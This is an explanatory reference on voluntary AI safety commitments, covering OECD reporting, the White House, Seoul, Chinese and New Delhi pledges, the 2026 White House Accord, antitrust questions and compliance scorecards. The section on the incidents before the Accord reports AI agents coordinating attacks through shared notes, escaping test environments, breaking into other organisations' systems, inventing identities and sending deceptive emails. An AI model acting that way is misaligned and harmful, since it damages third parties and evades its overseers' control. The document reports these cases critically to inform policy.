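More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to report, but only about 20 of them had done so by late November. Of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round, 16 reported again. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had by then gone more than a year without a new report, which is a ground for removal from the brand page. Even the companies that reported again did not do so yearly. OpenAI published its two reports nearly 18 months apart, though the revision of the questionnaire probably explains much of that delay. In its launch announcement, the OECD "invited" organisations to update their reports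 annually, which is softer than the rule in the pilot.

### Which leading developers have reported?

The table covers well-known developers of general-purpose models, up to late November 2026.

| Developer | Based in | First version (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Google | United States | Yes | Probably |
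| Microsoft | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | United States | Yes | Pledged, not published |
| Meta | United States | No | No |
| xAI | United States | No | No |
| Mistral AI | France | No | Pledged, not published |
| Cohere | Canada | No | Yes |
| AI21 | Israel | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | China | No | No |

The OECD lists one American report from October 2026 without a company name. It is very likely Google's second entry.

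The three American companies with the strongest public models have all reported at least once, which is an achievement for a voluntary scheme. The French organizations that have reported include a transport operator, a legal research company and a marketplace for freelancers, but Mistral AI, the best-known European model developer, has not yet published a report. Readers cannot use these reports to compare how American, European and Chinese developers test their most capable models.

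It is doubtful whether version 2.0 makes the reports more useful for such models, although fixed answer choices should make answers easier to compare, and a developer like Anthropic can no longer answer every question with a link. Separate questions for each role should also stop small firms' difficulties from diluting the information the OECD wants from model developers. The OECD has begun to use the new reports to study particular subjects, as in its *Governing agentic AI*.

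But fixed answer options also hide differences. Two companies can tick the same box for outside testing even if one gave testers two days with a model and the other gave them two months. A ticked box may be enough for the customers of a small firm that buys its models from someone else, but for a developer whose model might help to design a weapon, the important facts are which tests it ran, what the results were and what it did next. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a separate, lighter questionnaire for organisations that struggled with the main one, to avoid lowering expectations for the others. The OECD instead chose a single, simpler form with different tracks.

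Timing is a bigger problem for the most advanced models. A yearly company report can easily miss a model that the company trained, tested and released between reports. Bogen and colleagues suggested tying updates to events instead, such as a major incident or a jump in capability. That would suit frontier developers much better than an annual form, although somebody would have to decide what counts as a jump.

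The turn towards smaller firms does no obvious harm to reporting on frontier models, but it does little to improve it. It could also make the total number of reports a misleading measure of success. Of the 35 organisations that used version 2.0, perhaps five develop models near the frontier. If another hundred small companies report next year, the public will learn more about how businesses use AI, but nothing new about whether the most capable systems are safe.

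### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan has also built support for the code among governments through the Friends Group, whose members voluntarily support "the spirit" of the process. The group had 57 countries and the European Union as members by October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Members included the United States, India, Kenya and Vietnam, but not China. By March 2026 membership had reached 66.

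This is a much wider group than the G7, which shows that many governments are comfortable with the code's aims. Membership is little evidence of what they will do, because supporting the spirit of the process does not commit a government to put the code into law, press its companies to report or consider reports when it buys AI systems. Under the eligibility rules, a country can belong to the group even if its companies are not allowed to submit a report.

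The members met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Delegations from 34 of the 66 attended, nine countries sent ministers, and Brazil came as an observer, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). They adopted an Action Plan for the following year, which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes as voluntary. It consists mainly of meetings, training and shared information:

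- The OECD, Japan and Thailand lead workshops on the OECD's AI Principles and the Reporting Framework.
- Japan, Singapore and Fayston Preparatory School, the South Korean school that has reported in both rounds, lead a study of how the Hiroshima texts fit with other governance frameworks.
- The World Bank and Japan run courses to help members build up their own AI skills and infrastructure.
- SaferAI, a European non-profit organisation, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI.

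The workshops could lead organizations in more countries to report, and the study might reduce duplicated paperwork. But some entries in the plan only describe what a participant was already doing. Anthropic's, for example, lists its Transparency Hub, its research on how people use AI, and its safety framework. No government committed in the plan to making any of the code's eleven actions compulsory.

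Japan launched the Partners' Community for companies and other organisations in February 2025 with 16 members, and it had 38 by March 2026. Members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and campaigners such as CAIDP. Partners support the Friends Group's work, again voluntarily, and do not have to report on their own AI. Adobe and IBM are both partners, but neither has published a report. Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had advised the OECD on the first questionnaire went on to fill it in. They suggest that governments in the Friends Group could give good reports some weight in purchasing and funding decisions, which would give companies a commercial reason to write them.

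## What have AI companies promised together?

Companies report on themselves individually under the Hiroshima code, but they have also made joint promises in five main texts between July 2023 and September 2026. Governments or bodies close to them were involved in all five. The clearest promise about when to hold back a dangerous model dates from 2024 and the clearest about who should check a company's work dates from 2026, but no joint text yet contains both.

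### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a set of voluntary commitments at a meeting with President Biden. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders red-team new models before release;
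- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- do research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

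Most of this list reappeared three months later in the Hiroshima code. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a less powerful model without meeting them. The companies intended to keep the commitments in force until laws covering much the same issues took effect.

Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They included Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and the Canadian developer Cohere. Apple followed in July 2024.

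The main weakness of the commitments was verification. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Experts quoted in The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) thought that the companies were already doing most of what they had promised. Such promises are easy to make, but they can still be useful if they stop a company from quietly dropping a practice later.

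Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation for joint work on AI safety, according to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. It is one of the few standing organisations to result from a joint promise, but it has no power to inspect or punish its members.

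### Seoul, May 2024: a promise to stop

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the AI summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, and the number later rose to 20. The signatories were much more international than those of the White House commitments. They included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, as well as the large American developers.

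Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to deal with severe risks, and the text laid out how it should work:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, meaning levels of risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards.
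3. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. It describes what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, if no safeguard is good enough, it will not develop or release the model at all.

The Hiroshima code has no equivalent of steps 2 and 4. Companies that signed at Seoul accepted in principle that some models should not be released.

The company sets its own thresholds, however. It should consider outside views, such as those of its home government, but it does not have to follow them. Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds and both keep the promise. It is also up to each company to explain how outsiders take part in its assessments, if at all, and companies may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk. The Paris deadline was the most useful feature for outsiders, since anyone could check on the day whether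 a framework existed.

### China and India: two different lists

In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with a government research institute, published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. Zhipu had already signed the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models with red-teaming, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research.

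This is quite close to what American companies promised in 2023. The Chinese text falls well short of the Seoul commitments because it has no thresholds and no promise to hold a model back. The overlap still matters for an international code because companies in both countries have pledged to test models before release and to make some kind of public disclosure. They made these pledges in separate documents, and no foreign body has a role in checking the Chinese one.

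At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India's government announced commitments by American developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam AI. The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings, so that models work properly for people in poorer countries. Earlier texts largely ignored the harm a model can do by, for example, giving poor medical advice in Bengali. But the New Delhi commitments have little to do with dangerous models, and they added nothing to the Seoul thresholds.

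### The incidents before the White House Accord

The fifth promise came after the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to three of the companies that later signed it got into computer systems without permission.

The best-documented case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarises an account that two OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference. In early May, during an evaluation of an unreleased model, agents were struggling to complete security tasks under normal restrictions. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partly working attacks and assigned jobs. The episode ended in a breach of Hugging Face's systems.

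Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In a similar case, Irregular, an outside firm running a hacking test, mistakenly gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access. The model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made changes. Nolan reports that in evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as inventing identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

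All of this happened during testing, before or apart from any sale to customers, so promises that begin at a model's release would not have covered most of it.

In September the heads of the leading companies began publicly calling for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Amodei also wanted common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

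President Trump, who had called fears about AI "hoaxes", invited the industry to the White House on 29 September. The resulting text sets no limit on the rate of progress. Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a page of text followed by a page of signatures. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to AI that outperforms humans. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it calls for "four layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes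 most of the text.

**Internal controls.** Each company promises to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This last promise is clearly a response to the events of the summer. It is also the only part of the Accord that specifies a result rather than a procedure, so outsiders can recognise a breach.

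A separate internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The Accord leaves open whether this team can stop a training run or a release.

Under the Accord, each company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who judges whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" by the company. The assessor could therefore find that a weak set of controls was working perfectly. The Accord does not give anyone outside the company the task of judging whether the model is safe enough to release.

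An independent **board committee** receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. How independent it can be varies by company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive and controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he can vote out directors who displease him.

The Hugging Face breach is a fair test of what these layers might add. Good monitoring could have caught the agents' notes in May, when they were still only notes. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation, published on the day of the signing, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before. More monitoring doesn't help much when managers have already dismissed a warning. A way to bypass them might help, and the Accord provides one, since the checking team and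 the external assessor both report to directors. If this works, the board committee could be the most valuable layer, although it got the least attention.

The external layer has drawn the most criticism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. A company can choose, pay and replace its assessor. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) calls this a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is a good one, since in Meta's case the outside specialist was the source of the failure.

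The Accord does not require companies to publish the assessor's findings either, so customers and foreign governments may learn only that an audit took place. Amodei's employee-like access goes further in one respect by specifying how close evaluators get to the work, but only two companies have promised it.

### Meetings, dates and the missing penalties

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

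| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the same deadlines. The deadlines make the Accord much easier to check, because by February anyone can ask the six companies whom they hired and whether the committee met. The order is slightly odd, since the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards and may have little to audit against in the first weeks. It is unclear from the White House's statement whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their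 own.

A company faces no penalty if it misses a date or breaks the Accord altogether. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. He also listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

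The companies still face legal risk. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, brought under a California law on computer access and fraud. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If courts agree, a developer whose models break into other people's systems could owe damages whether or not it signed anything. That liability might do more to enforce the clause on hacking than the president's description of the Accord as "morally binding". However, victims can sue only after the harm has occurred, and they must prove a loss.

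Views of the Accord differ even among those who welcomed it. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as treating the job as done. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NPR he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". NPR also found that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

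Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed earlier commitments in 2023 and at Seoul. Some of the accord's signatories went on to join the Paris Call in November, alongside six governments.

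### The five promises side by side

The four questions from the beginning of this reference give the following answers.

| Promise | Whom does it address? | What does it require? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 US companies, later 16 companies | Testing before release, security, public reports, marking of AI content | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
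| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, from several regions | A published safety framework with thresholds; no release if safeguards fall short | The company; the public can see whether a framework exists | Nothing specified |
| China, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Safety teams, testing, data security, openness | Nobody independent named | Nothing specified |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | US and Indian developers | Findings on how people use AI; testing in more languages | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
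| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 US companies | Four layers of controls and audits | An internal team, an assessor the company hires, a board committee | Nothing specified; possible later law |

The last column of the table has the same entry in every row, across more than three years, but the fourth column has changed. In 2023 the companies promised outside testing in general terms, and in 2026 they promised to hire an outside assessor by a set date. The next section covers whether the companies did what they promised.

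### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

If six companies each hire their own auditor and use their own tests, nobody can compare the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan that could solve this problem. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before public release. He wanted it to have substantial funding, "likely mostly" from industry, so it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

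Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Certification would partly answer Desai's question about who audits the auditors.

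The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. It writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break the rules, and the firms fund it through fees. FINRA's power comes from the state, though on paper the arrangement looks like self-regulation, and it has worked well enough to last. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to such a body, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

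The AI companies would be copying FINRA without its federal oversight. They first wanted a body with that oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The founders have not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave and lose only its certificate. The Authority could gain some leverage if insurers, large customers or government buyers insisted on certified models, but none of them has to.

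It is safest to treat the Authority as a proposal with serious backers. The reliable reporting covers only the plan of late September, and the three companies behind the Authority do not appear to have announced a launch by early December, although some accounts say it already exists. It is also unclear whether the Accord's regular meetings and the Authority would produce one set of standards or two, because Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but are not among those three companies.

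### Could a safety agreement break antitrust law?

AI companies that agree on how they will behave attract the attention of antitrust lawyers, as any competitors would. Under Amodei's plan, for example, the leading developers would agree on how fast to advance as well as on safety standards.

The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds of agreement as illegal almost automatically, above all those in which competitors fix prices or limit what they produce. They weigh the harms and benefits of most others, including technical standards. So the legal risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do:

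- Warning a competitor about a trick that defeats safeguards carries little risk. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise concerns.
- A common test for dangerous capabilities is a technical standard. It is probably lawful if the companies do not use it to shut out competitors.
- An agreement that nobody will train a more powerful model until a certain date looks a lot like a limit on production.

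Good intentions may not make an agreement of the last kind legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that an industry cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The argument that racing makes AI unsafe is close to the engineers' argument. The president's signature on the Accord does not give the companies immunity either. In 1940 the Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies whose scheme government officials had informally encouraged.

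Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman disagreed and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Both can be right, since they may have different agreements in mind. A company doesn't need a waiver to test more carefully, invite evaluators in or delay a model on its own, and Altman described OpenAI as already "pacing our progress". But a company is much less likely to keep this up if its competitors do not, which is the reason for wanting an agreement.

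Public statements in favour of slowing down are probably legally safe by themselves. Courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives saying similar things in the same week is not enough. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with proof that companies had discussed the speed of development in private talks about a joint body.

Companies could use a formal exemption written for safety to shelter a deal that keeps prices high. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which agreements they would accept. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct, and it is probably all companies need for shared tests and incident reports.

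Guidance from the American antitrust agencies would not be enough to protect an agreement on pace. It covers only what the agencies themselves intend to do, so private plaintiffs can still sue, and those who win receive three times their losses. It would also not bind competition authorities in Europe or Asia. Antitrust law is therefore more a reason for governments to set any limit on pace than a reason to have no limit. Companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with one another, so a government could avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself.

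### Would the largest companies write rules that others cannot afford?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan for a standards body, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez did not object to guardrails themselves. He wrote that the dispute was "over who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Cohere has accepted guardrails before, signing the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024.

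Part of the worry is that an outside audit, a permanent monitoring team and an independent board committee cost roughly the same whether a company has a billion users or a thousand. The expense is trivial for Google, but it could determine whether a company with 40 employees trains its own model or rents someone else's. And if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic design the tests, they will naturally choose ones that suit the way they already work.

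Smaller developers have some grounds for suspicion. In August 2026 the US administration briefed leading companies on a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government a frontier model to review for up to 30 days before release. The administration decided not to publish the scheme, and one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room. People familiar with the scheme say it covers closed models but not open-weight ones.

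That omission could help or hurt open-weight developers. It spares them a review, which may help them catch up. But customers might come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, and a developer that cannot submit its model would then be at a disadvantage however much safety work it did. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected to the secrecy, arguing that the public cannot rely on a rulebook that only the companies have read.

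The usual reply to concerns about small companies is to tie duties to what a model can do. Most small companies build on other developers' models or train fairly weak ones, so a rule for frontier models would not apply to them. The Accord takes this approach, and it does not bind anyone who has not signed. A small company that does reach the frontier would still be covered by such a rule. A model that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous whether 40 people built it or 4,000, so there is no good safety reason to excuse the smaller company from testing, though there is good reason to help it pay. Government institutes could run the tests free of charge, or a standards body could scale its fees to revenue.

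It is harder to settle who should write the rules. The largest developers know the most about testing frontier models, so a body that excluded them would probably write worse tests, but they also have the most to gain from tests that their competitors fail. The charge of self-interest seems stronger against the Standards Authority than against the Accord, because three companies set up the Authority, which would write standards and certify auditors for the whole industry. The charge would be considerably weaker if the Authority gave seats to smaller developers and independent researchers and let outsiders comment on drafts. Its founders have not yet said whether they will do either.

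Even with more money and seats, open-weight developers would struggle to meet the Accord's first layer, which calls for monitoring during deployment. Such monitoring is largely impossible once the weights are public. If a later standard or law copies that wording, it could rule out open release without anyone having argued for that. A standard could instead ask open-weight developers for more testing before release, when they still control the model, and judge them on the results.

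## Have AI companies kept their promises?

The largest AI developers have kept many of their promises to test models and publish documents. Smaller signatories have kept fewer, and several never published the safety framework they promised at Seoul. The promise to hold back a dangerous model has the worst record, because four leading developers had weakened it by mid-2026.

Nearly all the evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves, so outsiders can usually tell whether a document exists but rarely whether the company follows it.

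### The White House promises, scored on public evidence

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got the point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

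The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, at 92.2%. That average is inflated because companies without models that generate sound or images got the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9%.

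Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average was 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it scored 100%, and the researchers reported both scores for it. Ten other companies scored zero. Companies averaged 34.4% on the commitment to reward outsiders for finding flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two showed red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House's list.

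The main weakness of this method is that it counts undisclosed compliance as noncompliance. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but have good security reasons not to disclose how, so the low score for weights is weak evidence of poor security. Wang and colleagues reply that each indicator on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

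The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect. And the scores don't measure whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, perhaps because the first group already did roughly what the commitments described.

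Some companies have published their own, more favourable accounts. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for reporting bugs without specifying that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments, and the researchers recommend this page as a model for other companies.

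For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 companies after the 2024 presidential election whether they would stick to the commitments. Only some, including Inflection, explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, though both were among the best performers.

### How many Seoul signatories published a framework?

The Seoul promise is easier to check because the safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

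| Status of the 20 signatories | Early 2025, soon after the deadline | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 11, including a draft from xAI | 12 |
| Published something else | 2 (IBM and Samsung) | 2 (IBM and Samsung) |
| Published nothing | 7 | 6 |

Nvidia was the company that moved up. It was one of four late signatories, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) did not list until 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework or a draft by early 2025.

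IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. The six companies without a framework were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The companies did worse on a stricter count. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies against every component of the promise and found that most had failed at least one. It listed Meta and xAI among the failures, though both had published something.

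### What the frameworks commit companies to

The core of the Seoul promise was to set thresholds and to stop if safeguards fell short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So at the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had published all three.

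*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, 2025) examined the same 12 companies' frameworks in more detail. It scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

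These scores are low partly because the researchers measured a young industry against the practices of much older ones. A fairer standard is what AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance. For example, most companies did not mention a senior executive responsible for risk, a routine post in a bank, and only Anthropic described one in detail.

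Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who would decide. It would be very hard to show that a company had broken such a promise.

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a careful company could score below a careless one that had written a longer document. They also checked only whether a commitment existed and did not assess its quality. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

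### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies about twice a year on a wider range of conduct. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. These ranged from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

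Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company did better than D+ in existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The table compares three assessments of the better-known signatories. They measure different things, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

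| Developer | White House promises, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall conduct, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
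| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column, so their lead is less likely to come from one team's choice of criteria. But all three teams relied heavily on published material, and these two companies publish a lot.

The index is a less precise guide to broken promises than the other two assessments. Some indicators cover things most companies never promised, such as endorsing an October 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume official documents are truthful.

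Some of its findings bear directly on the joint promises. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. This is consistent with a promise to test before release, but such a promise doesn't cover the period of internal use, when the incidents of summer 2026 happened. The reviewers also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for instance, offered to pay their outside testers.

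### xAI and the missing report on Grok 4

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Stelling and colleagues count this as a broken promise because xAI had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results. xAI published a model card in August.

xAI's framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out, so the company could argue that it had not yet promised anything. This is a weak defence, since the Seoul deadline for a finished framework had passed five months earlier. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them, and the final version, published in August, no longer included them.

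xAI made another change at the same time. In the February draft it had committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the final version it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. There could be good reasons for both changes, such as a threshold that turned out to measure the wrong thing. But xAI gave no clear justification, so outsiders can't tell a correction from a retreat. In 2026 the company did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, which it had not skipped since the first edition.

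### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic described its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it published version 3, which removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies do. One of the index's reviewers described the new position as "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors.

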